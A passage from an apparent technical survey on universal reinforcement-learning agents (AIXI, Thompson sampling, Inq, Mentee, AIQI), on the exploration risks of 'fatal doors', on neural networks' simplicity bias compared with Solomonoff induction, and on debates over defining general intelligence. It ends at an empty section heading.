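Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, prove three limits on deterministic policies. First, no such policy can be strongly optimal over all computable environments if the discount function is computable. In an environment where "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0, a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical except that, after that point, a long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never makes such a run, so it receives the same percepts as before and continues to get at most ½, while the best policy has a value of at least ¾.

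Their second result is that no computable policy can be even weakly optimal. The proof is another diagonal argument, in which the environment runs the agent's policy and gives a reward of 1 only for an action the policy does not choose.

The third limit applies when the discount function makes the planning horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. In that case no policy, even an incomputable one, can be weakly optimal. Finding a hidden reward can require exploring without a break for as long as the agent has already existed, and an agent that does this often enough to find every such reward loses too much reward while exploring.

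With a constant discount factor, weak optimality is possible in deterministic environments. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that fits the data. At step n, it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, which gives about 14 bursts in the first million steps. The length of a burst grows as log n. The bursts become rare enough to reduce reward only slightly on average, but they are long enough to discover any reward that matters within the agent's horizon.

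### Random exploration

Thompson sampling is a simpler way to keep exploring. The agent picks an environment at random, in proportion to the current weights, and follows that environment's best policy for one planning horizon. It then updates the weights and picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the optimal value approaches zero in every environment in the class. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps picking it and eventually learns what the best policy for it would achieve.

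This exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a choice among 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays slightly less than 1, say 0.99. One of the others pays 1, and the remaining 999 pay nothing. A Bayesian agent that discounts the future enough plays the first machine and gives up 10 units of reward over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and gives up about 500 units.

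Their paper left open whether a policy that uses randomness could be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that it can, provided its planning horizon stays bounded. Their agent, Inq, considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to learn more from. Inq has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. But unlike a deterministic policy that has stopped exploring, it never completely rules out a useful expedition. Inq is incomputable, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal, even with randomness.

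### What happens at the fatal door

Suppose a Thompson sampler faces the two doors and gives the treasure world a weight of 1%. Opening the left door never changes this weight, so each time the agent picks a new environment, it has a 1% chance of picking the treasure world and opening the right door. This takes 100 picks on average, whereas AIXI with the same weights would never open the right door. If the right door is fatal, the agent receives nothing forever after opening it, but it still meets the standard because no policy can do better from that point.

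Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove a general version for environments that never offer the agent a value approaching the maximum of 1. In such an environment, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or permanently lose any real opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, they call losing the opportunity "incapacitation", because an advanced agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act.

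The main step of the proof shows that the agent has to try everything repeatedly. Suppose that, in some situation that keeps recurring, the agent follows a certain plan only ten times. Some computable environment looks the same up to that point but gives a reward of 1 forever after an eleventh attempt. A strongly optimal agent must also do well in that environment, so it has to try an eleventh time. The same argument applies to the twelfth attempt and every later one. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 of them is below 1 in 20,000.

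A weakly optimal agent has nearly the same problem, since it must eventually either cause the event or reach a point where chances to cause it become increasingly rare. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out. Given such risks, the researchers consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

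The theorem applies to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, so it may not apply to an agent that rules out some of them in advance. Another way to avoid the theorem is to assume that mistakes are recoverable, which excludes environments with fatal doors. Leike and colleagues show that if the best policy can make up for almost any earlier mistake, Thompson sampling's average regret per step approaches zero under mild conditions on discounting.

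Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest goal, which is to do as well as a mentor instead of the best possible policy. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to the mentor, who could be a human. If Mentee's horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include the mentor's true policy, then in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. This guarantee does not make Mentee safe under every prior. When Mentee is not deferring to the mentor, it maximises expected reward like AIXI, so it will open a fatal door if it assigns treasure a probability above one half.

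### A world with two AIXIs

The guarantees above assume that the true environment is in the agent's class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although policies that come arbitrarily close to its value are. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside AIXI's class, so neither agent is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

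A Bayesian agent learns to predict the other agents around it if its prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to their actual policies. The grain-of-truth problem is that an agent that plans over a class of policies may be too complicated to belong to that class. Enlarging the class does not obviously help, because an agent that plans over the larger class may again be too complicated to belong to it.

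In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the program can itself query the oracle. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

Randomness helps when a program queries the oracle about the program's own output. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and a random answer is allowed in that case.

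We can define a class of environments and policies that programs with access to such an oracle can compute. Bayesian agents that plan over this class can belong to it, so each agent's prior can include the others. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson samplers over a class of this kind learn to play approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable multi-agent environment. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

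Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, as M's forecasts are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs such oracles for programs with any finite set of possible outputs, not just 0 and 1. Reflective oracles therefore make the theory consistent, but the agents remain impractical.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces environments with "universes" that include the agent. An embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so what it learns about itself can also be evidence about other agents.

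For example, suppose two copies of the same AI play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting. Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents. Under causal decision theory, the agent should defect, because its choice does not affect its copy's and defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the copy does. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and the mathematics of embedded agents does not settle the question.

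Meulemans and colleagues show that a universal prior makes an agent expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings. A universe that contains two copies of a million-bit program takes little more than a million bits to describe, while one with two unrelated million-bit programs may take two million, so the prior gives the first a higher probability. How much higher in a particular case depends on the universal machine.

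They use reflective oracles to give their agents a grain of truth, and prove that the agents' behaviour converges to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs about the universe. Those beliefs predict what actually happens, but they can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, as with the unopened door.

### A universal agent without a world model

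All earlier universal agents with proofs of optimality used a model of the environment. Kim and Lee's 2026 agent, AIQI, instead predicts its future reward for each available action. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small probability τ it chooses at random.

AIQI predicts the total discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded to one of a fixed number of levels. Its predictor is a Bayesian mixture, as in Solomonoff induction, but it mixes ways to predict rewards instead of environments. The agent cannot check a prediction until H steps later, so it rotates among at least H predictors. This way, the result of each predictor's last prediction is available before it makes another.

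The grain-of-truth problem arises for AIQI even without other agents. AIQI's future reward depends on its future actions, which depend on its predictors, so the predictors have to cover a process that includes themselves. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to satisfy this condition. They then prove that, for any ε > 0, with suitable settings, AIQI's value comes within ε of the optimum in the long run, with probability 1.

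The result shows that an agent can be universal without planning with a model of the world, but exploration remains dangerous. With two doors and τ = 1%, AIQI has at least a 0.5% chance of opening the right door each day, so on average it opens that door within 200 days.

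## Neural networks as approximations of a universal learner

AIXI and its relatives are impractical, but neural networks are in everyday use. A network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. One kind of network, the transformer, now handles text, images and sound, which used to need separate methods. Some researchers explain this breadth by suggesting that networks roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

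### What networks can represent

George Cybenko proved a well-known version of the universal approximation theorem in 1989, and Kurt Hornik proved another in 1991. They showed that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error ε > 0, some network with a single layer of units between input and output stays within ε of f at every point in the region.

In a network with one input, a unit with a very large weight acts as a switch that turns on at some threshold. Subtracting one switch from another leaves a bump, which is 1 between the two thresholds and 0 elsewhere. Fifty bumps of suitable heights can approximate, to within about 0.01, any function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope stays between -1 and 1.

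These fifty bumps are a histogram. With ten inputs, a histogram this fine has about 10¹⁷ cells, and the data give no information about the cells where no example falls. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training will find them or that weights that fit the examples will be accurate on other inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that Gaussian kernel methods, an older way of fitting smooth curves, can also approximate everything.

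Similarly, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. A language model is usually a transformer that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the earlier tokens in its context. It does a limited amount of computing per token, but it can write out intermediate steps and read them back. Its output can then record the history of a Turing machine, with one token per step giving the symbol written, the direction of movement and the new state. The transformer finds the symbol now under the head by looking up what was written the last time the head was in the same place.

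In 2021 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers with unlimited numerical precision are Turing complete, meaning they can simulate any Turing machine. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang later proved that a fixed number of bits per number is sufficient if the context is long enough for the calculation.

Real transformers have a limited context. Suppose a model sees only the last 4,096 bytes and always adds the most probable next byte. There are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible contexts, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the output repeats forever. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a finite context keeps transformers from being Turing complete. Ordinary computers have the same limitation because their memory is finite, so the limitation matters little in practice.

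Even full Turing completeness would establish only expressive universality. Ordinary networks start with random weights, unlike the specially built networks in Abbe and Sandon's theorem, so it matters which functions random weights tend to produce.

### Random weights and simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports which functions of seven yes-or-no inputs a network computes when its weights are random. Such a function gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 128 input combinations, so it can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The researchers took a network with ten layers of 40 units, which can represent all of them, drew random weights 100 million times, and recorded the function that each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity K with a Lempel–Ziv method,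 which looks for repeated patterns much as file compressors do.

The probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. Since the number of such functions grows roughly as 2ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the bias toward simplicity were slightly weaker, with probability falling as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

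To find out whether the bias affects learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions now dominated because there are so many of them. They then trained both kinds of network to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The network with the stronger bias made significantly fewer errors on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex ones.

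The researchers could also predict much of the outcome of training from the random networks alone. They used Bayes' rule to combine the probability of each level of complexity before training with how well functions of that complexity can fit the data. The prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions found in 1,000 training runs. So most of the relevant bias in this small system seems to be present before training starts. Mingard and colleagues expect gradient descent to add further biases, which may be important in large language models.

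Networks with a wider range of starting weights also did worse on two standard sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. This is weaker evidence, because the wider range also pushes a network into a chaotic regime, where small changes in the input can have large effects on the output. Some other effect of the wider range could explain the worse results.

Ebtekar and colleagues discuss a possible cause of the bias. Gon Buzaglo and others proved in 2024 that, in a wide network, the functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings. Narrow networks are similar to small circuits, which are related to short programs but not the same. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs.

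### Compressible data and simple sequences

A bias toward simple functions helps only if real tasks are simple. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether they are in 2024 by using trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets. Each label takes about as many bits as the network's log loss on it, and the total also includes the bits needed to describe the network.

For example, the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write directly. A network that always gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 would reduce this to 7,600 bits, so it would save space if its own description took less than about 158,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large savings on most of their datasets, including tables as well as photographs. By the counting argument, random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

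They also turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, but a small network designed for photographs still predicted the labels well. A bound based on the network's compressed size accounted for most of its accuracy.

To test language models, they used number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer expressions. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to simple sequences than the smaller versions did.

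GPT-3 could have acquired this bias from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. They measured the complexity of a ten-symbol sequence by the length of the shortest block that generates it when repeated. Simple sequences were again exponentially more likely. This rules out training text as the only cause, but a bias toward repetition is much narrower than a bias toward short programs.

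In the same year, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used language models as general compressors in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. These results are good evidence that the model can pick up unfamiliar patterns from its context. But because they leave out the size of the model (140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter), they are not good evidence that it provides a short description of the data.

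### Training on random programs

Solomonoff's bias can also come from training data. Suppose we repeatedly pick a source at random from some prior and train a network on a sequence from that source. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture for that prior. If the sources are random programs on a universal machine, this mixture is M. A large enough network with perfect training would therefore predict as M does. After training, its weights would stay fixed, and it would learn about each new sequence only from the context.

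Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), with limits on the programs' length, running time and output. Sterkenburg's representation theorem allows the programs to be drawn from distributions other than fair coin flips, and one such distribution produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers trained on program outputs also did well on other tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The best possible predictor for these sources is known, and the large transformers matched it over 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits.

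Ebtekar and colleagues note that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to neural networks too, so a network's success must be partly due to the bias it had before training.

Success on random programs also need not carry over to natural data. Li and Teng prove a bound for a predictor whose log loss is η bits above the ideal mixture's. If no source is more than C times as likely in use as it was in training, the predictor's total squared error is at most of the order of

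log C + Cη

With η = 0.01, this is about 20 for C = 1,000, but about 10,000 for C = 1,000,000. If useful patterns are very rare among the training programs, even a well-trained network may do badly on them. Choosing programs that make such patterns more common should therefore help.

### Pretraining without data

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the generator, to write the programs in a minimal universal language. The learner, a transformer, trains by predicting the programs' output byte by byte. Both networks start with random weights, and neither trains on natural data.

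To encourage useful programs, the generator's reward depends on how a program's output would change the learner's weights. The reward is high if the change lies along the line on which the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far, which favours patterns that the learner has begun to pick up but has not yet mastered. Rewarding unpredictability would fail, because random bytes are the hardest output to predict and the learner can learn nothing from them.

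The researchers tested the learner on text, images, speech, music, DNA and mathematical data. Its loss fell steadily with the amount of computation C, following the formula

loss = E + A · C⁻ᵇ

where E is the lowest loss the method can approach. For web text, b was 0.123, so using ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above E. Published values of b for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. But the learner would not catch up with those models, because its E is higher. No amount of self-play teaches it facts about the particular world that the text describes.

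Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on programs drawn from a fixed prior in the style of Solomonoff's. These networks improved much more slowly than the self-play learner and showed little ability to learn from examples in their context. The self-play learner could reverse strings and look up stored pairs with almost 100% accuracy after enough examples. In an addition task, it got the lower four bits of the sum right after about four examples and the upper four after about eight.

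As early as round 512, the generator had also written programs for arithmetic, geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci sequences. Of these five kinds, only arithmetic sequences appeared among 164 million programs drawn from the fixed prior.

The fixed prior and the generator use the same universal language, so the difference between them comes from how they distribute probability among the programs. A third option, training on sequences from randomly generated grammars, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

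All the models in these experiments had fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The learning rate and other settings were chosen using the loss on web text and DNA, so natural data had a small indirect influence. Using self-play as a first stage before ordinary training reduced the data needed from 496 to 320 million tokens for sound and from 588 to 421 million for images. However, the advantage in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and these reductions do not account for the computation used in self-play.

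### Does the comparison with Solomonoff explain anything?

Ebtekar and colleagues treat much of this work as preliminary evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate universal induction. They argue that a bias designed for one kind of data cannot explain success on so many kinds, but a bias toward data that short programs can produce might. They also see universal induction as a useful baseline for studying how real systems differ from it.

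Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison has any content. Every computable predictor approximates M on some universal machine, so the description fits a useless predictor as well as a good one. Calling the bias a preference for simplicity does not help, because any prior is such a preference in some language.

Sterkenburg applies this to Mingard and colleagues, who suggest that their results may have fruitful links to Solomonoff induction. He accepts that it is interesting, and possibly important, if a network's bias resembles a popular compression method and suits real data. But he rejects the inference from that method to a universal standard of simplicity. In his view, finding the particular bias is only the start of an explanation, which must then establish which kinds of data the bias suits.

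This objection succeeds against claims that leave the universal machine unspecified. It is weaker against a claim that fixes the language before the network is examined, because such a claim can be false. The 2⁻ᴷ result was testable in this sense, and networks with a wider range of starting weights did not fit it. However, that result concerns Lempel–Ziv complexity, which can be very different from program length. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of √2, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten them.

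So far, the evidence from untrained networks better supports a bias toward repeated patterns than a general bias toward short programs. Goldblum and colleagues themselves say that transformers do limited computation for each input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. In the self-play results, networks learned to reverse strings and add numbers, which takes more than repetition, but they learned these skills from programs that the generator had selected.

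### A test that could separate the two views

One could choose several ordinary programming languages and a time limit before looking at any network, then generate long sequences from short programs and measure a network's total log loss on each sequence. The test should include many sequences that standard compressors cannot shorten. If the network approximates M for one of these languages, its loss should exceed the program's length by at most a modest constant, however long the sequence is.

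Suppose a 200-bit program prints 100,000 binary digits of √2. A network close to M would have a total log loss of a few hundred bits on this sequence, while a network that detects only repetition would have a loss of nearly 100,000 bits.

The diagonal argument shows that every practical network will fail on some sequences, and if secure encryption exists, pseudorandom generators produce more of them. It would therefore be useful to know the range of program lengths and running times for which the bound holds. If this range were similar across languages and types of network, and grew with network size, researchers could use the comparison with Solomonoff induction to predict how networks behave on new tasks. If losses instead followed Lempel–Ziv complexity, or depended heavily on the network's design, Sterkenburg would be right that the explanation lies in the particular bias.

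Ebtekar and colleagues recommend looking for such a bias before a network has seen any training data. Drawing random weights, as Mingard and colleagues did, can detect only the strongest part of this bias. With 100 million draws, a function will probably not appear unless its probability is above about 1 in 100 million. Under a 2⁻ᴷ prior, that probability corresponds to a program of about 27 bits.

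## Human and machine generality

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether people and AI systems are general. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our sense of being general is an illusion. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder quotes both in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

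Hassabis conceded that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both human brains and foundation models (large networks trained on broad data, such as language models) approximate Turing machines.

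### Computing anything and learning anything

The comparison with Turing machines is correct as a claim about expressive universality. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating by fixed rules, so a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program. A transformer with an unlimited context can do the same.

Hassabis's claim about learning does not follow, because a universal machine still needs someone to supply the program. The diagonal argument proves that no computable learner can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, as the comparison suggests, then for each person there is a computable sequence that the person would never learn to predict.

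Weaker versions of Hassabis's claim that brains are "extremely general" are true. For any computable function, a teacher who knew a program for it could give a person instructions for computing it. Universally consistent learners also exist, but they include the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which few people would call generally intelligent. These results are too weak to establish Hassabis's full claim.

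A month later, Hassabis said current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). The two remarks are consistent because an architecture that could run any program may still lack many human skills.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun takes the no-free-lunch theorems to show that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He is right that the share of tasks is small, but the number can be very large. If 1,000 inputs with yes-or-no labels are unseen, any learner labels at least 600 of them correctly for only about one in seven billion possible functions. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible functions, so that share contains about 10²⁹¹ of them.

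The theorems also do not determine which functions a learner can learn. Solomonoff's predictor M predicts almost all long strings badly, yet it learns every computable sequence. If this makes M specialised, calling humans specialised does not distinguish them from the most general predictor in the theory.

LeCun objects to the word "general", but in the same conversation he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

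### Chess by hand

LeCun's favourite evidence is chess, since a $30 gadget can beat almost anyone at it. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

Suppose the gadget carries out a billion elementary steps for each move. A person with its program could do the same calculation by hand, but at one step per second each move would take about 32 years. So the person can compute everything the gadget computes, as Hassabis's argument implies, but not within the time limits of a game.

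LeCun and three co-authors returned to the argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. They add that Turing-completeness would make little difference, because limited memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply to any argument that infers what people can actually do from what they could do with unlimited resources.

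Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because it is easy to write a program that beats him. This shows that people are not universally optimal when the competitors include chess programs on modern computers, but not that people learn few things. They themselves want to measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks, which a comparison of final playing strength does not measure.

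### Does no free lunch favour specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They propose aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. One of their main premises is the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. They conclude that a system meant to handle everything computable is infeasible and that specialised systems will outperform general ones.

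Under the no-free-lunch theorem, when performance is averaged evenly over all functions, a program built to predict protein structures and a learner built for many purposes both do as well on unseen cases as random guessing. The specialist has an advantage only if proteins matter more than the tasks on which it does worse. An argument that specialists are better therefore needs a premise about which tasks matter, and adding that premise means giving up the even average that the theorem uses.

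Their claim about feasibility has better support, because the diagonal argument rules out success on every computable sequence. But they also apply the argument to the Legg–Hutter score, which requires only a high weighted average over environments. Because the weights have a finite sum, some finite set of environments carries 99% of the total. An agent could therefore score close to the maximum by mastering only that set, although the set may be enormous.

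Their argument from energy does not depend on the theorem. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount per task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better on them. The argument assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Memorising the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 means learning a million entries, but column addition is one short procedure that also works for larger numbers.

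Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but it can also do harm when they compete for the same capacity in a network. How much breadth hurts performance is therefore an empirical question, with evidence on both sides. They cite AlphaFold as evidence for specialization. DeepMind designed it specifically to predict protein structures, and it greatly improved on earlier methods. On the other side, a language model trained mainly on text compressed photographs better than PNG did.

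A forecaster can cover many specialties with little loss of accuracy. By the regret bound, an equal mixture of 1,024 specialist forecasters loses at most 10 bits more in total than the best of them. The main drawback is the computing time needed to run them all, which some large networks reduce by sending each input to only a few specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues count such networks as evidence for specialisation, and allow that one system might match a specialist at protein folding if it contained specialised parts. But many people would call such a system general if it could also fold laundry well.

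A stronger argument in the paper is that planning is computationally intractable in the worst case, so an agent that accepts only a restricted range of problems can avoid the hardest ones. However, a broader agent could also give up on those problems and still solve the easier ones.

The missing premise about which tasks matter appears in the definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which covers tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined this term and leave the choice of definition to others. Yet they call other definitions of AGI inconsistent for limiting the range of tasks. They do have good reason to object to human-centred definitions, because matching people may be too narrow a goal for AI.

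### Learning efficiency

Six years before Hassabis, François Chollet distinguished generality from universality in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He calls a system general if it can handle entirely new tasks anywhere within the range of human experience, though he concedes that this is general only "in a limited sense". He defines universality as the ability to handle any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe, and does not consider it a reasonable goal for AI. Even universality in this sense excludes most of the functions in the no-free-lunch theorems. Hassabis's "general" system, which can learn anything computable, is closer to what Chollet calls universal.

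Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated scope of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge, the amount of experience it had and the difficulty of the generalisation. Skill alone does not show intelligence, because developers can produce it through built-in knowledge or extra practice. For example, a program that checks every possible continuation plays noughts and crosses perfectly but does not generalise at all.

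Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. On this measure, the first is more intelligent. A fair test also needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise the developers may have solved the problem and written the answer into the program.

This definition avoids the no-free-lunch theorems by stating its scope. But it uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by program length, so it also depends on the choice of reference machine. For small puzzles, the constant introduced by changing machines could be larger than the programs. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also questions whether learning efficiency captures everything we mean by intelligence, though it accepts efficiency as one sign of intelligence.

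### Matching an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. It scores them in ten areas, such as mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory. The choice of areas is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities. Each area contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

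GPT-5 got the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Its overall score therefore depends heavily on how one combines the scores for each area. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats generality as adequate performance in every area and compares ways of averaging. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, is zero because one score is zero.

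No theorem prevents a system from reaching 100%, because the standard covers a limited set of human abilities. For the same reason, a full score would not show that the system could learn everything. The scale also has a ceiling, so a system with full marks for mathematics cannot raise its score by proving new theorems.

Chollet warns that developers can prepare systems for tests designed for people. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by specifying abilities instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can add new tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds another gap in their definition, which does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

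Psychologists inferred a "general factor" in human intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. These correlations describe differences between people, and they could exist even if everyone failed at all tasks outside a narrow human range, so they do not show that people are general in the sense LeCun disputes. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have largely debated general intelligence without using this literature.

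### Is generality undefined?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim to have AGI is undefined unless it specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way to score performance, and a budget for resources such as computing time and data. The proposed definition has nine conditions. The condition for breadth is

P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the permitted failure rate. An agent that knows history but cannot add will pass if most of the tasks are about history and fail if most are about arithmetic. This example is enough to establish the main claim, that the same agent can be general under one distribution and not under another.

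Several of the stronger claims go beyond their proofs. Majumdar states that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make an agent fail, but the proof replaces a share of the tasks larger than δ, the permitted failure rate, with a task that the agent fails. If δ is 5% and the agent currently fails 1% of tasks, replacing 5% of the tasks in this way makes it fail the condition, but replacing 1% does not. A theorem about robustness has a similar problem, because its proof works only if δ is zero.

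Another theorem shows that an agent's lowest average score over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. This is supposed to rule out AGI that does not depend on the distribution, but it is not enough by itself, because an agent may do well even on its worst task if the family of tasks is small enough. In the nineteen-number example, two observations identify any of the 361 straight lines, so one learner predicts all the other values correctly under every distribution over those lines. To rule out such a learner for a larger family, we need a separate proof that every agent fails on some task, such as the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem.

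Majumdar also argues that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it meets the definition. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. However, Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever. If all agents must stop within a fixed budget and the list of tasks is finite, an evaluator can decide the question by running each agent on every task.

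The basic point is still right, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same point about universal learners. But some comparisons need less information than Majumdar's definition requires. If one system does at least as well as another on every task in a family, its average performance is at least as high under every distribution over that family.

### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". He argues that any being that can create explanations by guessing and criticising, as people do, can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Memory and speed limit people in practice, but computers and other tools can extend both. Deutsch therefore expects no mind to have explanations that humans could never understand.

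His argument draws on the universality of computation. If an alien's thinking is a computable process, a person with enough time and paper could carry out the same steps. But this is again expressive universality. Carrying out the steps of an explanation differs from finding it, and may also differ from understanding it.

A theorem about finding explanations would need a definition of an explanation, a class of things to explain and a standard of success. Deutsch describes good explanations informally, as ones that are hard to vary while still accounting for what they explain. The closest formal model is probably Gold's identification in the limit, in which no computable learner can identify every computable sequence.

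Deutsch could reply that this model leaves out most of science. He rejects the idea that scientists derive theories from observations, and real scientists can also choose experiments and invent new concepts. This reply would stop the negative theorem from refuting his claim, but it would not supply a theorem that supports it.

### Breadth and gaps in late 2026

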